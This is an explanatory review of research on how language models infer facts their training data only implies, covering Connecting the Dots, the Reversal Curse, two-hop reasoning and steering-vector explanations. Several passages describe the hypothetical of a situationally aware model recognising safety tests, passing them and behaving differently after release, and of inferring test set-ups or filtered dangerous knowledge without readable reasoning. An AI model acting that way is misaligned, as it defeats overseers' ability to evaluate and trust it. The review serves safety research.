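# Connecting the Dots: how language models infer facts that their training data only implies

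## Inductive out-of-context reasoning and the earlier work behind it

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a large language model's ability to infer a fact that appears in none of its training documents, using evidence scattered across many of them, and apply it to new kinds of question. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced the concept in *Connecting the Dots* and built five tasks to test for it. One proposal in AI safety is to keep a model ignorant of something dangerous, such as how to synthesise a pathogen, by deleting it from the training text. But descriptions of standard laboratory procedure would probably stay in, and those contain hints. This led the researchers to ask whether a model can still infer a fact from the remaining text after every explicit statement of it is removed.

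Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Both stages change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model picks up a pattern from examples that the user puts in the prompt. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, so a person can read it. Treutlein and colleagues gave models the evidence through finetuning alone, with no examples in the prompt and no chain of thought.

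### The formal definition

The definition starts from a latent fact, z, that appears in none of the training documents. One generator, φ_T, produces the training documents D from z, and another, φ_E, produces the test questions Q from the same z. Q must differ in form from D, answering Q well must require z, and the prompt must contain nothing from D. In the paper's Paris example, z is the fact that "City 50337" is Paris, D consists of distances between City 50337 and known cities, and Q includes questions such as which country City 50337 is in or what people commonly eat there.

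Any one distance fits a ring of places on the globe, so the model needs several to identify Paris. Combining this evidence is the "inductive" part. "Out-of-context" means that the test prompt asks about City 50337 without giving any of the distances. The test questions also differ in form from the training data, since a model might learn to predict further distances and be unable to do anything else with the codename. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues explain in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that the cases they worry about would take precise reasoning, such as checking for contradictions, where simple pattern matching would go wrong. Some of the questions also require knowledge that isn't in D. A list of distances contains nothing about food, for example, so the model has to combine the city it inferred with what it learned about France in pretraining.

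### Chatbots that a model has only read about

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) introduced the phrase "out-of-context" in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They finetuned a model on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string. Separate documents in the training data defined the strings, for example by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. The model answered new questions about a string better when the training data included a correct definition of it. They called this "out-of-context learning", as opposed to in-context learning, because the definition was not in the prompt.

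Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, borrowed the term from an early version of that work and gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its calling code, and Quokka gives the same sentence whatever the input. The team finetuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of these habits, without any examples of the chatbots' responses. At test time, the model received a chatbot's name and a question, but no description of the habit. It had to respond as that chatbot would, without first reasoning in writing.

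Plain finetuning failed. The largest GPT-3 model, trained on 300 copies of each description, scored at most 6%, against 2% without finetuning, and the researchers attributed the gap to noise in their automatic grading. Accuracy rose to 17% when the copies were replaced with 300 different versions of each description written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". It rose again when the team added worked examples for three other chatbots that were not part of the test, but the same model then scored anywhere from 5% to 42% depending on the format of the prompt. With one of those formats it scored about 100% on Quokka's stock sentence and about 0% on Pangolin's German. Even the smallest models learned to recite the descriptions when asked, but only larger models acted on them.

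A harder version spread the information over two documents. One described Pangolin's habit, and another named the fictitious company that makes Pangolin. The prompt mentioned only the company's assistant, and the best model reached 9%. Berglund and colleagues still count this as out-of-context reasoning, because with one particular prompt GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test questions, even though nothing in that prompt pointed to German. That is a fair argument that the ability exists, but weak evidence that anyone could have relied on it in 2023.

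Their last experiment was about whether such reading could steer later training. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scores well. The prompt, in English, asked LLaMA-7B for a film review in the role of Pangolin, and the score for a reply y was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y),

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 with the cheerfulness of the review and is_german(y) is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise. Models that had read about Pangolin found the German bonus quickly. After 500 training steps 88% of their replies were in German, and their average reward was 9.16. For comparison, the team finetuned models on the same data minus the Pangolin descriptions, which made up less than a tenth of it. Those models never found the bonus. Their reward levelled off at about 0.95, close to the most that a cheerful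 English review could earn.

### Why the authors cared: situational awareness

Berglund and colleagues wanted early warning of situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. Their full definition has three conditions. The model knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it; it can recognise which of those stages it is in; and it connects this knowledge to itself. They illustrate the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He now knows the fact, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

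A situationally aware model could be hard to test for safety. Its training data may well include papers and code that describe the tests. If it could recognise a test and recall those documents without prompting, it could pass the test the first time it saw it and behave differently after release. This requires out-of-context reasoning, which the authors chose to study because they could measure it in models that they believed had at most weak situational awareness.

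Treutlein and colleagues (2024) share this second motive. They point out that training data probably mentions safety tests in general without containing the exact set-up of any one test. A model that tried to undermine a test would have to infer that set-up from indirect evidence, without a chain of thought that overseers could read. They thought this was beyond the models of the time, since their own tasks were simple and the results were brittle.

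The two papers differ in their training data. Berglund's team trained models on stated facts, such as "Pangolin answers in German" in hundreds of wordings, and tested whether the models would act on them. Treutlein's team left out the fact itself and used data that only implied it, such as distances to City 50337. A filter that searched for statements of the fact could catch every description of Pangolin, but it would find nothing to remove among the distances.

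### The Reversal Curse

Another result from September 2023 gave reason to doubt that models could make such inferences. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that training a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may learn who Tereshkova was and still be unable to name the first woman in space.

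To test this, the team invented celebrities that no model could have encountered before. One training sentence, for example, gave the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" as Uriah Hawthorne. When questions followed the order of such sentences, giving the description and asking for the name, the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly 96.7% of the time. When questions reversed the training order, accuracy was at most 0.1%, and the model rated the correct name no more probable than a random one. Larger models did not help, nor did more paraphrases, a dataset of 40,000 documents, or the inclusion of other facts in both orders. GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time. That comparison is less conclusive because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data.

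The same models can make the reversal when "A is B" is in the prompt, so they can do the logic, and the weakness lies in what they retain from training on a sentence. This weakness gives reason to doubt that models could infer a fact from thousands of fragments in their training data. However, Treutlein and colleagues found that models finetuned to compute a function's output from its input could also work backwards from output to input. They suggest that the reversal curse applies to arbitrary links between unfamiliar names, whereas their functions were simple and the models had already learned about inversion in pretraining, but they did not test this hypothesis.

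Later work has reduced the reversal curse but not eliminated it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen strings intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Chain of thought also helps. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models that reasoned in writing about what they had learned in training clearly outperformed models trained on augmented data, including on strict reversals, although they still struggled to reverse a fact directly.

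### Combining facts without a chain of thought

Researchers now use the term more broadly than in 2023. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a primer by a co-author of *Connecting the Dots* and both Berglund papers, applies it whenever a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and the reasoning does not appear in the context window (the prompt and the model's own output). The reasoning may happen in the forward pass, the single run through the network that produces each word, or partly over the course of training. Evans's example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" at once has presumably combined two facts internally, her birth in 1989 and the winner for that year. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning, because the model chains two known facts rather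 than inferring a latent one. Evans concedes that it is often impossible to be sure that a model reasoned rather than memorised the answer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out memorisation by inventing the facts. They finetuned four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models did well with a chain of thought but scored at chance without one, even though they recalled each individual fact perfectly. Forcing a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to store the two facts in the order it would need them did not help. The same model had some success when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt.

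It also had some success when only one fact was invented. For example, the team finetuned it on the favourite programming languages of fictional people, then asked who created those languages, which it knew from pretraining. Accuracy rose to roughly 20%. Balesni and colleagues suspect that when both facts are new, the model learns two unconnected forms of "Hay", one for producing it as an answer and one for looking up facts about it. They say they cannot explain why one fact from pretraining helps so much. The food question about City 50337 resembles this mixed case because the model learns the link from the codename to Paris in finetuning but already knows about Paris from pretraining. That may be part of why models can answer it at all.

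Models have improved considerably at this since GPT-4. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) asked models questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" and required them to answer immediately. The questions combined facts in ways that models were unlikely to have memorised, and the answers could rarely be guessed.

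| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance when it had to chain four facts. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Greenblatt had to use a workaround to stop Gemini from reasoning before it answered, and thinks there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

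Even so, the trend has already proved one forecast wrong. In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed adding uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died as a test. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 tries. But Greenblatt's questions all use facts from pretraining, so they don't show whether newer models could also combine two facts learned separately in finetuning, a task on which GPT-4o had scored at chance.

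## The five experiments and their results

The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* date from 2024 and mostly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The researchers finetuned both through OpenAI's online service, so they could not inspect the models or see exactly how the finetuning worked. Each finetuning run taught a model several latent facts of the same kind, such as the identities of five cities.

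| Task | Latent fact | Documents per run | GPT-3.5 runs | GPT-4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which city a codename stands for | 25,225 | 10 | 5 |
| Functions | Which function a codename stands for | 96,000 | 10 | none |
| Coins | How biased a coin is | 6,000 | 24 | 8 |
| Parity Learning | Whether a variable is 0 or 1 | 32,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Mixture of Functions | Which two functions produced the data | 6,000 | 20 | 10 |

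Each document is very short, usually one question and its answer. The researchers varied the wording or the code to keep models from overfitting to one template. A model's score on a test question is the probability it assigns to the correct answer, averaged over the runs.

### The baseline

A model asked to define an unknown function may sometimes reply "x + 14" whatever its training data contained. The same model before finetuning is a poor baseline for measuring this, because it has never seen the codename and often refuses to answer. A refusal never contains the correct answer, so almost any finetuned model would seem to do well by comparison.

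For most questions, the team therefore compared each finetuned model with itself, using shuffled prompts. They measured how often the model answered "x + 14" when asked about the codename for that function, and used as a baseline how often it gave the same answer when asked about other codenames. A model that replies "x + 14" to everything gets the same score both times, so it doesn't beat its baseline. In the Functions task, a model that always gives one of the 19 definitions has an average baseline of 1/19, or about 5%. For the multiple-choice questions in Locations, the team used the model without finetuning as the baseline, because it will pick a letter even when it would refuse an open question.

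### Locations

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. One training document has a question about the distance between Santiago and City 50337, with the answer 11,800 kilometres. In another, City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. Every prompt begins with an instruction explaining that a GPS company encodes real cities by number, so the model only has to work out which city the codename stands for.

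The team tried to stop the model from identifying the hidden city by shortcuts. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, since a list of places just outside Paris would reveal it. The team also added a random error of up to 200 km either way to each distance, so that the model could not match the distances to figures memorised in pretraining. The documents compared each hidden city with 500 known cities, using five wordings of the distance question and five of the direction question, for a total of 5,000 documents per hidden city. Another 45 documents compared it with the hidden cities, including itself.

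GPT-3.5 learned to predict distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. When the team asked which city a codename stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time. The food question also requires linking the city to its country's cooking. For Paris, one version listed boeuf bourguignon alongside dishes from nearby countries, such as beef Wellington and the Dutch kaassoufflé. GPT-3.5 gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five options.

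When the choices were France and its closest neighbours, even an untrained model tended to pick the country in the middle, so Connecting the Dots used the countries closest to Belgium instead. These include France, the correct answer, but do not surround it.

The team chose all five hidden cities because they are famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The model apparently used the distances to find the right region, then picked the best-known city there. The 56% therefore probably overstates how well GPT-3.5 could identify an obscure city from equally good evidence.

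### Functions

In this task, each of 19 functions had a random six-letter codename. Each training document was a few lines of Python that imported a function and printed its value for one input, followed by the output. If f(19) gives 6, for example, the function might be x/3 rounded down, but x − 13 would fit equally well. To answer a test question, the model had to write a Python definition of the function behind a codename, and the team ran that definition on a range of inputs to check it.

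GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions, but struggled with more complex ones that both multiply and add. It could also work out a function's input from its output, despite the Reversal Curse. For example, if a codename stood for x − 1 and the prompt gave the output as −76, the model had to supply the input, −75.

GPT-3.5 may simply have seen these functions and examples of their outputs many times in pretraining. To test this explanation, the team repeated the experiment with 20 functions that add or subtract a constant, usually a large and arbitrary one. The model did well even on x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in pretraining data.

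Combining two functions was much harder. The team tested whether a model that had learned f and g separately could compute f(g(x)), or f(x) plus or minus g(x). This was too hard without help, so it was the only task where the team trained models on a test format. They finetuned the models on combinations of eight of the functions, then tested them on combinations of the others. Even with this help, and with inputs limited to between −15 and 14, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points on composition and 20 on addition and subtraction. Balesni and colleagues found a similar limit when GPT-4o failed to chain two facts that it had learned separately in finetuning.

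Results also differed sharply between very similar functions. GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no ability to define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not state which. Connecting the Dots gives no explanation for the gap between x − 1 and x + 5, and says that some of it may be noise. Some codenames also caused problems. With one that began with "py", the model sometimes replied with the kind of memory address that Python prints for a function.

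A reader of the post that announced *Connecting the Dots* asked whether a model's definition of a function agrees with its own predictions. One of the authors checked and found only a weak correlation, about 0.16, between how well a model predicted outputs for inputs beyond the training range and how well it defined the function. One model trained on 1.75x scored 82% on such predictions, but none of the definitions that the author listed was correct. They included 2x, 3.5x and 15.72x. Asking a model what it has learned can therefore produce a wrong description of a function that it computes fairly well.

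### Coins

Inferring a coin's bias takes many flips, whereas a few input-output pairs are enough to identify most of the functions above. Each document in this task is a short program that flips a coin with a codename such as KLS, followed by one result, such as "H". Every run used four coins: two fair, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The favoured side had a probability of 0.7 in half of the runs and 0.8 in the others. The training set contains only 120 distinct documents (15 program templates, four coins and two outcomes), so the bias shows only in how often each one occurs.

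One reflection question supposes that someone flipped KLS 100 times and asks whether 70 or 80 heads is more likely. Answering it reliably takes a lot of data. Suppose that an observer flips a coin n times, counts the heads H, and chooses 0.8 if H reaches a threshold t and 0.7 otherwise. If both biases are equally likely at the outset, the probability of a mistake is

½ · P(H ≥ t | bias 0.7) + ½ · P(H < t | bias 0.8).

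For a coin with bias p, the number of heads in n flips has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). With 122 flips, the 0.7 coin gives 85.4 heads on average with a standard deviation of 5.1, and the 0.8 coin gives 97.6 with a standard deviation of 4.4. A threshold of about 92 is roughly 1.3 standard deviations from either mean. In a normal distribution, about 10% of outcomes fall beyond that distance on one side, so the observer is wrong about 10% of the time. The paper's exact calculation confirms that 122 is the smallest number of flips that brings the error below 10%. Getting it below 5% takes 200 flips.

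Each run supplied 1,500 flips per coin, which is ample, but every model favoured the answer 0.8, including those whose coins had a bias of 0.7. Models trained on 0.8 coins favoured it more strongly, and the team could use those probabilities to sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. The models had clearly learned something about the true bias, but the sorting relied on comparing them with one another. Anyone who questioned a single model trained on a 0.7 coin would probably have got the wrong answer.

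One possible reason is that the models had learned exaggerated biases. When they predicted flips, they gave the favoured side of a 0.7 coin a probability of about 0.82, and that of a 0.8 coin about 0.97. A model that chooses 0.8 for the 0.7 coin is therefore consistent with its own predictions. Connecting the Dots suggests that the exaggeration came either from the models' earlier training on human feedback, which can distort their probabilities, or from some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's finetuning. Rescoring the reflection questions against the exaggerated biases gave inconclusive results.

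The models did better on questions about the direction of the bias, such as whether to bet 25 or 75 on heads. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on these but could not tell a biased coin from a fair one, while GPT-4 could do both.

### Parity Learning

This task has eight hidden variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each document is a program that adds up between four and six of them and prints the result modulo 2, which is 0 for an even sum and 1 for an odd one. A smaller example with three variables, made up here as an illustration, shows how such sums can reveal the values:

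- X1 + X2 = 1
- X2 + X3 = 0
- X1 + X2 + X3 = 1

All three equations are modulo 2, and none determines a variable on its own. But X1 + X2 = 1, so the three-variable equation becomes 1 + X3 = 1, which gives X3 = 0. Then X2 + X3 = 0 gives X2 = 0, and X1 + X2 = 1 gives X1 = 1.

The real training data was a little easier than this. The program that generated it could draw the same variable more than once, and two copies cancel out modulo 2, so A + B + B + C + C equals A. Counting the possible draws shows that about 18% of the five-variable sums reduce to a single variable, which is about 6% of all documents. A model that learned to cancel repeats could work out some of the variables' values from single documents, although no document states them.

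When asked directly for a variable's value, in Python or in English, GPT-3.5 gave the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the value, for instance to divide it by 3, choose which of two words to print, or judge whether two variables were equal. For some of these questions, the team included a few worked examples with other variables in the prompt, because models whose training answers were all 0 or 1 were less able to give other kinds of answers without them.

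### Mixture of Functions

In the other four tasks, a codename stands for what the model has to learn. Dangerous knowledge that ordinary text only implies might have no such label, so Treutlein and colleagues designed Mixture of Functions to test whether models could learn without one. For each run, they picked two functions from a list of five: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, ⌊x/2⌋ and x mod 2. Each document applies one of the two functions to three inputs and shows the outputs. One document turns 76 into 75, 45 into 44 and −19 into −20, so its function is x − 1. Another from the same run turns −26 into −78, so its function is 3x. The documents don't name the functions or mention that there are two.

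The reflection question shows a prompt in the training format with the outputs blanked out, lists all five functions, and asks which could have produced the missing numbers. An answer is correct only if it contains exactly the right two, so a pair picked at random would be correct one time in ten. The models' scores were low but above the baseline. They also beat the baseline when the team asked how many functions there were, or what the largest or smallest possible output was for a given input.

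GPT-3.5 had learned to predict the training data almost perfectly, so it was far better at using the pattern than at describing it, as with the function 1.75x. Even its modest success at describing the pattern may be partly due to the blanked-out prompt, which improved the scores. Connecting the Dots suggests that the models probably still tied what they had learned to that prompt's format, in which case the format partly served as a codename.

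### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3

GPT-4 had higher average scores than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team ran on both models. They didn't run GPT-4 on Functions because of the cost. In Locations, GPT-4 had also learned the training task better, with an error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. In the other three tasks, the two models predicted the training data about equally well, so a better fit to that data cannot explain GPT-4's higher scores. The team had chosen the tasks and training settings using GPT-3.5, which should have favoured that model. But the two models may differ in architecture and in how OpenAI finetunes them, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

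Meta's Llama 3 allows a cleaner comparison, between versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, but the team tested it only on Parity Learning. Both versions beat the baseline. The 8B model did better on the reflection questions, and the 70B model did better when it had to insert a value into text or use it to choose between two words. These results don't fit easily with a simple rule that larger models are better at inductive OOCR. The Llama models also trained on 12 times as many examples as the GPT models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

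Treutlein and colleagues report that basically every task they tried worked once they had adjusted the difficulty of the tasks and the test questions. The finding that models have this ability therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice of these five tasks, but the size of the scores does depend on that adjustment.

### Replication on a newer model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the Locations and Functions experiments on Gemma 3 12B, an open model that Google released in 2025. They used LoRA, a form of finetuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When they added these weights throughout the network, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning on either task. When they added them to only one layer, the model did well on the function 3x + 2 for a range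 of early and middle layers. With Tokyo as the hidden city, accuracy was non-trivial only for a few middle layers.

Wang and colleagues think training a single layer probably helps by preventing overfitting to the training set. Their result confirms that the effect also occurs outside OpenAI's models and finetuning service. A negative result can also depend on the training method, since a team that had only tried training the whole network would have concluded that Gemma could not do these tasks.

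Evans's reading list from March 2026 includes no other rerun of the five tasks. It does include a related 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky financial choices without ever mentioning risk, and the models then described themselves as risk-loving. Wang's team also reproduced a version of this experiment on Gemma, where training the whole network worked about as well as training the best single layer.

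## Where the inference takes place inside the model

A finetuned model could arrive at "Paris" in two ways. It could identify the city during training and store the result in its weights, or it could memorise the distances and work out the city only when asked. *Connecting the Dots* suggests that the first is more likely, based on a comparison with in-context learning.

### The same evidence in the prompt

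Connecting the Dots also tested GPT-3.5 without finetuning, by putting up to 200 relevant training documents in its prompt for each question. GPT-3.5 scored worse this way than the finetuned models on all five tasks. It essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning, and it beat the baselines on the two function tasks by less than the finetuned models did. If GPT-3.5 cannot identify a city from distances in its prompt, it probably can't do so by recalling those distances within a single forward pass. The paper concludes that GPT-3.5 probably learns the latent fact during finetuning.

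The comparison between finetuning and in-context learning was uneven, since finetuning supplied up to 32,000 documents relevant to a question. But in-context scores barely rose between 10 and 200 documents, and 200 would be enough for an ideal reasoner to tell a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin. In Parity Learning, eight independent equations determine all eight variables. The ban on chain of thought probably hurt in-context learning too, because the model could not write out algebra. But the ban makes sense for this argument, because the finetuned models also answered without a chain of thought.

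The team also chose tasks to demonstrate inductive OOCR and did nothing to improve the in-context scores, so the results don't show that finetuning is generally the better way to learn. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model could reverse invented facts of the form "A is B" almost perfectly when they were in its prompt, but scored near zero after being finetuned on them. Those tests required the model to apply logic to stated facts, whereas the tasks in *Connecting the Dots* required models to combine many weak clues. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested artificial languages and found that finetuning did better than in-context learning on strings like those in the training data, and that the two did equally well on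 strings unlike them.

A model can also score low in context when it has partly worked out the answer. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that open models can encode a new pattern from the prompt internally and still struggle to use it. GPT-3.5 may therefore have located some of the cities without being able to name them. Failing to locate a city, or to use that location, would also hinder a model that tried to answer by recalling its training documents.

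The argument is weaker for better models. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 when the documents were in the prompt, and Greenblatt's tests show how much models have since improved at combining facts without a chain of thought. A current model might be able to make the inference when it is asked the question, which GPT-3.5 could not do.

### Is it reasoning?

A commenter on the forum post by Treutlein and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, using the function x − 176 as an example. GPT-4 can already discuss x − 176 if someone types it into the prompt, so the model must have some internal state that represents it. The commenter described three steps:

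1. The earliest layers of the network read the codename.
2. Slightly later layers enter a state that amounts to "the idea of x − 176".
3. The remaining layers draw inferences from that idea and produce the output.

On this view, pretraining has already built everything except the link from step 1 to step 2. At first the codename activates every concept to a tiny, random extent. Each training example then slightly strengthens the codename's link to x − 176, because that makes the model's predictions more accurate. Once the link is strong enough, the model can define or invert the function, just as it could if the prompt had named it. The commenter found the results unsurprising and doubted that "reasoning" was the right word, unless producing any word counts as reasoning.

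Evans uses the word more broadly, to include inductive inference during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. The two sides mostly agree about what happens but disagree about whether the word applies to gradual adjustment of weights. The word fits the food question better, since the model still has to get from Paris to France to a French dish after someone asks.

One co-author agreed that this kind of explanation made sense, but replied that models learn to predict the training data much more reliably than they learn to state the latent fact. If training only had to link a codename to a concept the model already had, a model that predicted well should usually be able to name the concept too. The weak correlation of 0.16 between predicting outputs for new inputs and defining the function also counts against the simplest version of the explanation. This correlation isn't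 decisive, because many of the wrong predictions outside the training range looked like noise or calculation errors, which a model could make even if it represented the right function.

Mixture of Functions is another difficulty because it has no codename to link to a concept. The commenter suggested that the prompt's format could activate the concepts instead, as the authors also suspect, or that any input might. Even then, the model would have to represent a pair of functions, and its poor scores suggest that this is harder than linking one name to one concept.

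Another reader, more worried than the first, thought that if training can create a concept that appears in no document, later training could build further concepts on it, until the model relied on patterns that nobody knew how to test for. GPT-3.5 showed little sign of this, because it could barely combine two functions it had learned separately.

### Finding the link in Gemma

*Connecting the Dots* could not look for such a link inside OpenAI's models, but Wang and colleagues could look for one inside Gemma 3 12B. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers, called its activations.

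LoRA, the form of finetuning that they used, adds two thin trainable matrices, A and B, to each frozen weight matrix W. For an input x, the output becomes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx,

where α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is the number of rows in A and of columns in B. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary finetuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 64 adjusts 512,000. The second term contains everything that finetuning has added, so researchers can compute it for each token and examine it separately.

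A steering vector is even simpler. It is a fixed list of numbers, v, that researchers add to the activations for every input, so that h = Wx + v. A suitable vector can make a model more cautious, for example, or turn its answers towards a particular subject.

LoRA with a rank of 64 could add a very different vector at each token. To find out whether it did, Wang's team trained it on a single layer and ran two texts through the model: a training example and an unrelated passage of naval history. They took the vectors that LoRA added at the last 20 tokens of each text and compared all 780 pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The absolute value was close to 1 for almost every pair, so LoRA had learned to push the activations along nearly the same line in both texts.

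Similar directions don't prove that the direction causes out-of-context reasoning, so the team extracted it and added it to the original model as a steering vector. For the function 3x + 2, the vector alone produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably than LoRA did.

They then replaced LoRA with a single vector, which they initialized randomly and trained on the task data while keeping all of Gemma's weights frozen. They added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. On the test questions for Locations and Functions, these vectors did as well as LoRA or better.

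This is much better evidence than the comparison with in-context learning. Training changed only what the model adds at the codename, so everything that turns this addition into a definition or the name of a city must already have come from pretraining. The result closely fits the commenter's three steps. Wang and colleagues propose, as a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the model already represents the concept and uses it for many purposes, and that training steers the model towards it.

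Some of the inference could still happen when the model answers a question. For instance, a vector might encode only a region of the globe, and later layers might then determine the city. This would fit GPT-3.5's confusion of Ankara with Istanbul.

### What one vector does not explain

The steering-vector account describes the cases where Gemma succeeded, which did not include LoRA on every layer. OpenAI has not disclosed its finetuning method for GPT-3.5, so the original results may have come from a different kind of change to the model.

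The original models also had more to learn in each run, since GPT-3.5 learned five cities or 19 functions at once, while Wang's team describes its data in terms of one hidden city or one function. A single direction added everywhere would push all 19 codenames towards the same function, and comparison with the shuffled-prompt baseline would reveal this. A model would need a different vector for each codename. This is possible in principle, but the Gemma experiments don't show that ordinary finetuning produces such vectors.

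Treutlein and colleagues had suggested a version of this, in which the model might store the latent fact in the codename's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. They doubted it was quite that simple, because their models recognised a codename even when a leading space changed how it split into tokens. The models could also pick the right codename when given the value, which looking up an embedding would not explain.

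To make "City 50337" mean Paris, Wang and colleagues built a vector by taking the average activations for "Paris" and subtracting those for the codename. Vectors built this way worked well in early layers, but the vectors learned in training pointed in quite different directions, and repeating the training from another random start gave another, dissimilar vector. Many directions apparently lead to the same answers, so training may not have to find one particular "Paris" location in the model. The team also looked for the words closest to the direction that LoRA had learned for Tokyo and got unrelated fragments such as "teger" and "URI", so an overseer could not have identified the city from the vector.

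Wang's team did not test Mixture of Functions, the task that fits the codename explanation worst, but another of their results suggests that a fixed vector could contribute there. They trained Gemma to choose risky options only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and a single vector, always added at the last token, was enough to produce this behavior. The vector seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, so adding the same vector can have different effects in different prompts. It is unknown whether this could also make a model describe a mixture of two functions.

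### Reasoning from stated facts

Two other studies examine the mechanism behind deductive OOCR, in which a model has to infer the consequences of facts in its training data. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added new tokens to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained only the embeddings of those tokens. For example, a model trained on v1 < v2 and v2 < v3 would be tested on whether v1 < v3.

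Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. When the data contained only true statements of order, Llama answered "yes" to nearly everything. It scored at least 97% on true comparisons such as v1 < v3, but 1% on false ones that reversed the order. After training on a more balanced set, it scored 61% when comparing items two steps apart and 90% when comparing items nine steps apart.

That pattern is evidence against the model chaining the facts together at question time, because accuracy should then fall as the chain gets longer. If training instead gives each token a rough position on a scale, distant tokens are easier to tell apart, just as distant numbers are for people. Shaki and colleagues found that the new embeddings, averaged over ten runs, lay along a curve much like that of Llama's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 99. They conclude that the core of the reasoning happens in training.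 The evidence is strongest for ordering, since accuracy on chains of equalities was close to chance and fell slightly with length.

*Generalization or Hallucination* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) finetuned five models on where invented people live and which language a fifth of them speak, then tested the models on the language the rest speak. When the links between place and language matched the real world, such as Parisians speaking French, the models almost always ranked the correct answer first. The team then replaced these links with arbitrary ones, such as between the country where someone lives and the programming language they use. Guessing among the five answers of the right type would give the correct one an average rank of 2, where 0 is the top. The models did better than that in 17 of 20 combinations of model and link.

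Huang and colleagues call this second case hallucination and attribute it to the same mechanism as the first. The label is a little harsh, because a person who read that every known resident of one country codes in Java might also guess Java for the next resident. But the result shows that the models learn associations whether or not those associations have a causal basis. When the link is arbitrary, the task is also partly inductive, since the models must learn the rule from examples before applying it.

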